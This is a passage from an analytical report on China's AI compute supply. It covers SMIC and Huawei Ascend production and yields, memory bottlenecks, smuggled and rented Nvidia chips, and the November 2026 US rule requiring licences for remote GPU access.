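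TSMC pioneered the 7-nanometre generation in 2018, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. TSMC also used DUV machines at first, so DUV doesn't rule out good yields at this generation. But TSMC switched to EUV for finer chips, while SMIC has had to keep using DUV. Electronics360 reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves towards quadruple patterning.

SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC can't get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process with the machines it has.

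Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die, the piece of silicon that the factory cuts from the wafer. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that 70 percent of the dies work for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

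This probably explains why Huawei made its AI dies smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of the dies used in these chips. The Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the phone chip's defect rate, the smaller die would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

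Die size may also partly explain why published yields for SMIC vary so much. Blablová and Rahman compared a yield below 50 percent at SMIC with 90 percent at TSMC. Soha's *Huawei vượt lệnh cấm vận Mỹ, sản xuất 1 triệu chip AI*, a Vietnamese report on a CSIS study, gives a yield of about 20 percent for SMIC's production of the large 910C. Tom's Hardware gives the same figure for the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. In March 2026, the research firm TechInsights predicted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. Two months later, in *The $100 Billion Question*, it thought that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields. Huawei had already used this approach in the 950.

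### From wafers to H100-equivalents

This example follows a year's supply of SMIC wafers through to finished Ascend 950s.

| Step | Input | Reported or assumed | Result for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for Ascend chips | 10,000 a month | Assumed | 120,000 wafers |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | Calculated from Epoch AI's die size and a 300-millimetre wafer | 17.2 million dies |
| Yield | 40 percent | Reported for advanced chips made on older machines in China | 6.9 million good dies |
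| Dies per chip | 2 | Reported | 3.4 million pairs |
| Share that survives packaging | 75 percent | Reported for the 910C in early 2025, assumed for the 950 | 2.6 million chips |
| Performance per chip | 0.505 of an H100 | Reported speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion | 1.3 million H100-equivalents |

The number of wafers is an assumption because estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it now makes about 20,000. SemiAnalysis projected 60,000 for 2026. The example allocates half of the lower figure to Ascend chips because SMIC also makes phone processors and Cambricon's chips.

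At a yield of 20 percent, the same wafers would give 1.3 million chips instead of 2.6 million. Both figures exceed the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026. If the inputs are roughly right, SMIC can make more processors than Huawei can turn into finished chips.

Enough memory alone wouldn't let SMIC match TSMC. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Supplying the same computing power with Ascend 950s would take about 177,000 SMIC wafers a month, well above the 100,000 SMIC hopes to reach for all its advanced chips.

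### Huawei's output and the Ascend 950

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, which fits the estimate for that year if production sped up in the second half, when a new version of the Ascend 950 was due. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. That percentage compares the two companies' yearly output, but China's installed stock also includes imported Nvidia chips.

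The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, according to the Hudson Institute. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the upper figure is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The Institute for Progress put America's output at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so the uncertainty about Huawei's output, though large relative to that output, is tiny relative to America's.

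The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt. The model can process the whole prompt at once, so this stage needs a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. The 950DT suits the second stage, in which the model writes its answer piece by piece and must fetch its internal numbers from memory for every piece. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, two and a half times that of the 950PR.

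Both versions perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100, which began shipping in 2022. On the scale used in American export rules, they score about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the older 910C. At 4 bits, a lower precision that suits inference, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either version. The first 950PRs were also weaker than Huawei promised in its roadmap. CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026) reports that they perform 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second instead of 2,000, and have 112 gigabytes of memory instead of 128.

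The gap between the chips is somewhat smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives Nvidia's chip 3.4 times the speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Shortages could already have made the 950DT worse value than this, because Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised its price by 60 percent. Software is a further disadvantage for Huawei. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia because it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

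Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970. The 970, due in late 2028, would be Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960 chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. A widely quoted forecast that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027 compares Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. If the 960 arrives on the new date and is twice as fast as the 950, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast as Huawei's best chip. The 970 is still due in 2028, so Huawei's four-year lag behind the B200 is unchanged. The earlier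 launch doesn't give Huawei more parts, either. At the event where it announced the new date, Huawei admitted that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### A projection from 2025, checked against 2026

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that Huawei's yearly output of computing power would equal about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures come from a high case that McGuire called very aggressive, though people often quote them as his best guess. In his median case, the percentage starts below 3 and falls to 1.

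| Chips made | Huawei, McGuire's median case | Huawei, McGuire's high case | Huawei, Epoch AI's later estimate | Nvidia, McGuire | Nvidia, Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | | 10.1 million | |

McGuire assumed that Huawei's output would be half 910Cs and half 950s in 2026, and all 950s in 2027. For Nvidia, he assumed a new chip each year that would make up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

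Huawei did better than his median case. His high figure for 2025 was double the highest public estimates of the time, and Epoch AI now uses it as its main estimate. Huawei's 2026 output is halfway between his median and high cases, and it provides just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, which is close to his high case. Nvidia made fewer chips than he assumed, but they were powerful enough to keep the ratio close to his forecast.

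His conclusion that Huawei remains far behind held up, even though he and most other analysts underestimated how many chips it could make. The 2 percent figure for 2027 is less certain because it assumes Huawei makes the Ascend 950. If Huawei made 4 million of the faster 960s instead, its share would be around 4 percent. But it would need enough memory for all 4 million, and it made 1.5 million chips in 2026 partly by using up foreign parts that it can't easily replace.

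McGuire also thought Beijing was refusing Nvidia's H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing has since turned away most of the better chips too, which suggests he underestimated its wish to protect Huawei's market.

### The memory bottleneck

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. A 910C uses eight of them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile and expects it to run out in 2026. For that year's 1.5 million chips, it estimates the following sources of memory:

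| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these estimates, only 16 percent of Huawei's chips contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI based the figure for smuggled memory on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls it highly speculative. Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. It uses memory that CXMT can make in large quantities, and is meant for tasks that don't need much bandwidth.

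Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has started making HBM3, the generation South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. HBM is hard to make because a single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had an 82 percent chance of being good, an eight-layer stack would work about 20 percent of the time and a twelve-layer stack only 9 percent. This may be why Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to carry 96 gigabytes in eight-layer stacks, instead of the 144 gigabytes Huawei has also announced.

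A low yield also leaves a lot of room for improvement. If CXMT raised its yield from 20 to 60 percent, it would triple its output without buying another machine. CXMT is expanding too, and according to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis estimates that it will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

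Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it depends on Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would still give it about 100 times Huawei's total. By then, Huawei's main problem would be shifting from memory to processor quality. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

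Huawei's prospects look better over a longer period. In an optimistic scenario in which China produces much more memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least twelve times its projected output for 2028. If Nvidia's production stayed at its 2028 level, the ratio of its yearly output to Huawei's would fall from about 100 to 1 to about 7 to 1 in two years. The size of the American lead in output therefore depends on Nvidia continuing to grow.

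### Bigger clusters and cheap electricity

Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the Huawei system has about 1.6 times the raw speed of an Nvidia system with 72 B300s, but uses more than five times as many chips. Huawei has deployed over 1,000 such systems, according to City News Service.

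The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* repeats Huawei's claim that the SuperPoD has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144 system. The NVL144 has 72 chips, and its name counts the two dies in each chip separately. Huawei's figure therefore implies that each Nvidia chip has about as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950s.

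Connecting so many chips also creates delays. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system. Data between distant chips crosses shared links, where it may have to wait. The delays matter less if programmers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, which is easier for some models than for others. Many recent models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text, and a large system can spread the experts over many chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well its largest systems perform.

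China can concentrate its chips in large clusters, but this doesn't increase its total supply. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Those 160,000 chips are also half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

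At 4-bit precision, the 950PR needs about four times as much power as a B300 for the same amount of calculation. That could be a serious drawback in a country where electricity is expensive or scarce, but McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. Electricity also costs little compared with the chip. A 600-watt chip running all year uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $530 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a 950DT costs $20,000.

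Cheap power therefore makes it practical to run inefficient chips, but China doesn't have enough of them to take full advantage of it. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips from 2026 used 600 watts, they would need about 0.9 gigawatts, half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Electricity could matter more by limiting American data centres. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes energy supply and transmission as the main constraint on data centres outside China. If American companies had to leave chips in warehouses for lack of power, the gap in working compute would shrink even if the gap in chip production didn't.

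### When China could make competitive chips at scale

Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency in AI chips are often much more optimistic than forecasts of how well those chips will perform. The bank UBS estimates that domestic firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Bernstein expects domestic capacity to exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

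These forecasts can all be true, since China could supply almost all of a protected home market while making a few percent of what Nvidia makes. Bernstein's forecast is harder to reconcile with what SMIC expects. In November its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said an industry-wide capacity shortage would last until mid or late 2028 and computing chips might remain scarce after that, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Part of the disagreement may come from counting processor capacity but not memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, but most of them would have no HBM.

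Estimates of China's lag in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also differ. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it at one generation and Epoch AI at two. Futurum credits CXMT with shipping equivalents of HBM3E, but only a fifth of China's HBM3, an earlier generation, reportedly works. A company can ship samples of a new generation years before it can make millions of reliable stacks, so Epoch AI's figure seems the better guide to how many chips Huawei can finish.

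The most optimistic observers look at whole systems or at the Chinese industry's direction. Inc. Russia reports that Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley thinks packaging, rack design and optical networks are narrowing Huawei's technological gap with Nvidia. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". He pointed to progress at 14 and 7 nanometres, processes that TSMC mastered years ago. At the other extreme, McGuire thought it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap. On his assumptions, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip output by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

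Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold almost twice as many transistors in the same area without finer printing. Huawei says its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, fits 54 percent more transistors into each square millimetre. China has a large packaging industry, and American export rules do not cover many of the tools needed for stacking.

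A phone chip is much easier to stack than an AI chip because it is small and runs cool. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of all pairs will have two good dies, but if only 12 percent of large AI dies work, about 1 percent of pairs will. AI chips are also harder to cool because they draw hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack logic on a much finer process. Stacking could come sooner, because Huawei announced in September that the Ascend 970 and 980 would use a new "Tao architecture". But the name doesn't necessarily refer to stacking, since Huawei uses a similar one, Tau Scaling, for its whole approach to moving data faster.

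### What a Chinese EUV machine would change

An EUV machine would let SMIC print in one pass patterns that now take several. That should raise its yield and speed up production, and would also let it move to finer processes. If SMIC doubled both its yield and the number of transistors per square millimetre, it could get roughly four times as much computing power from each wafer, though Huawei would still need enough memory to use it.

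China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited by *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an unsigned website. ASML took about five years to go from a prototype to volume production, according to the same site. On that schedule, China would reach volume production around 2030 or 2031, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's view that Chinese-made advanced lithography is unlikely before 2030.

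Five years may be too short, depending on what counts as a prototype. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in mass production until about 2019. A machine can produce the right light and print a working chip long before it can process thousands of wafers a week without breaking down. China already knows that the technology works and can hire people who have worked on it, but it also has to replace foreign suppliers of mirrors, light sources and other parts. If China also needed 13 years, volume production would begin in the late 2030s.

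Less advanced Chinese machines are further along. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says that several of its "dry" lithography machines have run reliably on production lines and processed more than 10 million wafers in total, Global Times reports. Dry machines can print a chip's coarser layers, but SMIC needs immersion machines for its most detailed ones. Chinese industry figures quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* say that the next three to five years will determine whether Chinese tools can move from working prototypes to volume manufacturing. A short slowdown of AI development would probably end before a Chinese EUV machine affected it, but a decade-long pause could give China time to put one into mass production.

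## Rented and smuggled Nvidia chips, and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese laboratories get only part of their compute from Huawei's chips. They also use Nvidia chips, some imported legally and some smuggled, and rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Renting was largely open to Chinese companies until November 2026, when the US Commerce Department began to require licences.

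### China's compute by source

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting already document nearly 300,000, which is close to the bottom of that range. The true figure is probably higher than the documented one because much smuggling goes undetected.

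An earlier estimate looks much smaller, partly because it covers a single year. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year.

Epoch AI finds that the documented 300,000 H100-equivalents equal roughly a quarter of the compute that China made itself or bought legally. China's domestic chips and legal imports therefore came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 800,000 chips from 2025 would account for about 600,000 of these if all were 910Cs. This split between domestic chips and imports is rough, because some of the Huawei chips were weaker models, while Huawei's earlier output and its Chinese rivals' chips would add to the domestic total.

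Rented compute is the hardest part to estimate. The table below uses the Institute for Progress's share for rented compute, rounded up to a quarter, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

| Source | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 600,000 | 24 percent | Huawei's 2025 output, counted as 910Cs |
| Legal imports | 600,000 | 24 percent | Remainder of the 1.2 million |
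| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 27 percent | Epoch AI's median |
| Chips rented abroad | 620,000 | 25 percent | Institute for Progress's share |
| Total | 2.48 million | | |

If smuggled chips made up only a fifth of the supply, as the Institute for Progress estimates, there would be about 440,000 of them. That is also well within Epoch AI's range, so the two estimates of smuggling are compatible. The figure for renting has less support, because Hindustan Times reports the institute's share without explaining how it was calculated.

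Renting could also matter more than the table suggests. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total by more than 60 percent. Rented chips would then provide at least 37 percent of the compute China uses. But the calculation assumes that share and doesn't establish that Chinese companies rent that much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of the lack of information about renting and smuggling.

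### Why published ratios differ

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on which of these chips count as China's. The next table compares installed stock and assumes, as in the discussion of H200 sales, that America had 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had fewer, all three ratios would be lower.

| Chips counted as China's | China's stock | American to Chinese stock |
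|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips and legal imports | 1.2 million | 11.7 to 1 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.86 million | 7.5 to 1 |
| The same, plus smuggled and rented chips | 2.48 million | 5.4 to 1 |

The last row assumes that American companies own the rented chips, so it subtracts 620,000 chips from America's stock and adds them to China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan's range, between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, would fit a count that includes few smuggled chips. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could put the middle ratio anywhere from 9.4 to 1, at the low end of Epoch AI's range, to 5 to 1, at the high end.

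Ratios of yearly additions are much larger. The Institute for Progress's production figures for 2026, cited by the Hudson Institute, put American output at 43 to 111 times Huawei's. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei give a ratio of about 26 to 1. These production ratios show how far ahead American industry is, but they exaggerate the gap between the two countries' laboratories, because some of the American chips end up in China or in data centres that serve Chinese customers.

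So a politician who cites 5 to 1 and another who cites 100 to 1 could both be right. The lower figure is the better guide to the models that Chinese laboratories will train next year, because it includes the chips they can use. The production ratio better indicates how the stock of chips will change.

### How renting became the main way round the chip rules

The October 2023 export rule covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't specify whether that included chips that a data centre in Malaysia kept and rented to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that cloud computing fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced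 AI chips, and companies there built data centres to provide compute to China.

Washington may have had reasons for letting Chinese companies keep renting chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that renting let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept business with American cloud providers, and gave the US access it could later threaten to withdraw. The first reason matters for any agreement to slow AI development, because a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using, which is hard for outsiders to check when the chips are in a data centre in China.

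The Commerce Department had been working on the rule for some time when it came under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer that the US government had reportedly wanted to put on a trade blacklist. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

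### Who needs a licence

The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. For simplicity, the rest of this section refers to Chinese customers.

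A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese customers access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", according to the rule text quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). TPP is the total processing performance score from the earlier export rules, and the limit equals about 758 H100s or H200s. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally abolishes, would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

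The limit applies to the chips provided to Chinese customers, whatever the data centre's total size. A centre in Malaysia with 5,000 H100s could provide 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay under the limit, but 800 would exceed it. Two centres that each provided 400 would together exceed it if they shared work "as a unified whole".

If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers after its chips arrive, its operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. This also applies to foreign data centres that American companies run. The rule covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman still requires a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer who uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

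"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier must ask who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre won't or can't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

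To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also makes it harder for foundries to make advanced chips for designers that the US government hasn't approved. This matters for Huawei because TSMC made many of the dies in its 910C.

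### What stays open

Chinese companies can still rent small amounts of compute. The limit of 758 H100s is enough for experiments and for serving a modest number of customers, but far too few to train a frontier model. OpenAI had more than 2,000 times that much compute at the end of 2025. Renting just under the limit from many unconnected data centres wouldn't help much with training, because the chips couldn't work together on one large run.

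The rule also has an exception for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those that online shops and social networks use, though the provider has to report the arrangement. It doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so it helps ByteDance recommend videos but not train a language model.

Data centres inside the United States may be the biggest remaining gap, because the new requirement applies only to chips that go to foreign countries. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May that selling chips to a company operating in America isn't an export, even if a foreign company owns it, so the bureau has few tools to restrict remote access there. A Chinese laboratory that loses its chips in Malaysia might therefore be able to rent others in Virginia, though Congress or the White House could end that access at any time.

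The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of it. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it. It's unclear why the bureau would need the bill if it already had that power.

A foreign operator would still take a risk by ignoring the rule while lawyers argue about it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators without a licence could lose access to future exports, and that the Commerce Department may act against countries that tolerate evasion. A data centre that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips would soon have trouble keeping its other customers.

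Some operators may also have already broken the 2023 rule. The bureau now maintains that the rule applied to a data centre if a Chinese company was using more than half of its compute, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* expects this to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. An operator that may have broken the rule has a reason to drop its Chinese customers before February.

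### If the rented compute disappeared

A limit on renting can affect new models sooner than a ban on chip sales, perhaps within months, because it takes away compute that laboratories are already using. Renting is also the only one of the four sources that Washington can cut off after the chips are running, since it has no way to recall a smuggled chip, for example.

The table shows how the compute available to China would change if rented chips fell by half or disappeared. The first case uses the Institute for Progress's share. In the second, rented chips add 60 percent to what China has at home, in line with King's calculation. Both cases assume that the chips return to American use.

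| | Rented chips are a quarter of supply | Rented chips add 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 2.48 million (5.4 to 1) | 2.98 million (4.3 to 1) |
| Renting falls by half | 2.17 million (6.3 to 1) | 2.42 million (5.6 to 1) |
| Renting disappears | 1.86 million (7.5 to 1) | 1.86 million (7.5 to 1) |

By the Institute for Progress's estimate of the rented share, China would lose an eighth of its compute if renting fell by half and a quarter if it ended. By the higher estimate, it would lose about 19 percent in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Either loss would happen only once, and the ratio between the two countries' compute would then depend again on how many chips each added.

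The loss would probably reduce training compute more than these totals suggest. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Chinese companies already run some models on domestic chips but have mostly preferred Nvidia's for training. A lab that did half its training on rented chips abroad and nearly all its inference at home would lose half its training compute if it lost those chips, but a much smaller share of its total compute.

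Losing 620,000 H100-equivalents would set China back by most of a year of Huawei's production, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026. China would have installed those Huawei chips anyway, so they don't offset the loss. The replacements would also be harder to train on.

### The first effects

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thinks his company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

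Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are more exposed. They lose money and have to keep releasing new models to raise more, whereas Tencent and Alibaba can cover a bad year from their other businesses. Hindustan Times reports that Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for the smaller laboratories. A Shanghai investor also worries that engineers will leave if they don't have chips to work with.

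Companies that build products on top of AI models have noticed little effect so far. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told The Korea Times that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do have no need for the most powerful chips.

It's too early to attribute much of this to the rule. Existing rental arrangements can continue until February, so the companies are partly describing a shortage they expect. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China in the same week, and American laboratories have been cracking down on distillation. The Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen was referring to both the chip restrictions and the limits on distillation when he spoke of a short-term "total lockdown". A better test will be whether Chinese laboratories release fewer or weaker models in the second half of 2027, after they have released the ones they trained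 on rented chips.

### Stockpiles, middlemen and domestic chips

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. These should reduce the rule's effect on the three companies, which need help least. Smaller laboratories would benefit only if the three rented some of the chips to them.

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could make a bigger difference. The reported 600,000 chips there each count as one H100-equivalent, so together they almost exactly match the compute that China rents abroad on the estimate above. If Beijing let them into the mainland, they could replace nearly all the lost rented compute in raw speed, and laboratories already know how to train on them. Beijing has so far kept them out, but it made that choice when Chinese laboratories could still rent chips abroad.

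New middlemen could also appear. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks they might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Moving to another country doesn't make an arrangement legal, because the limit applies worldwide and covers indirect access, but it might make it harder to notice, at least until suppliers start asking the new data centres about their customers. Governments and companies are also making chips easier to trace. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations.

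China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule, and Chinese analysts expect the rule to speed up the switch to domestic chips, the state-run Global Times (2026) reports. Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, thinks the switch will become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

More demand won't produce many more chips in the short run, however, because Huawei is short of memory. The rule could sooner increase the effort Chinese laboratories put into Huawei's software. As long as they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they had little reason to struggle with an unstable system at home. DeepSeek, which once gave up on training a model with Huawei's Ascend chips, is now reportedly training its next flagship models on them. If it succeeds, other laboratories will be able to get more out of the Huawei chips they already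 have, and they would keep that gain even if Washington later allowed them to rent Nvidia chips again.

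## How Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier

American laboratories have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet recent estimates put the best Chinese models only three to nine months behind. If compute alone determined the lag, it would be longer. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 20 months to reach the leader's current level, and one with a fifth would need about 14.

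Chinese laboratories make up for their disadvantage in chips partly by learning from American models and partly by using their own chips well. If American progress stopped, they would soon have nothing new to learn from, but they could still use their chips well.

### DeepSeek, from V3 to V4

In early 2024, Chinese companies openly depended on American models. The start-up 01.AI had topped a ranking of open-source models with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA, and industry insiders put China at least a year behind, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*.

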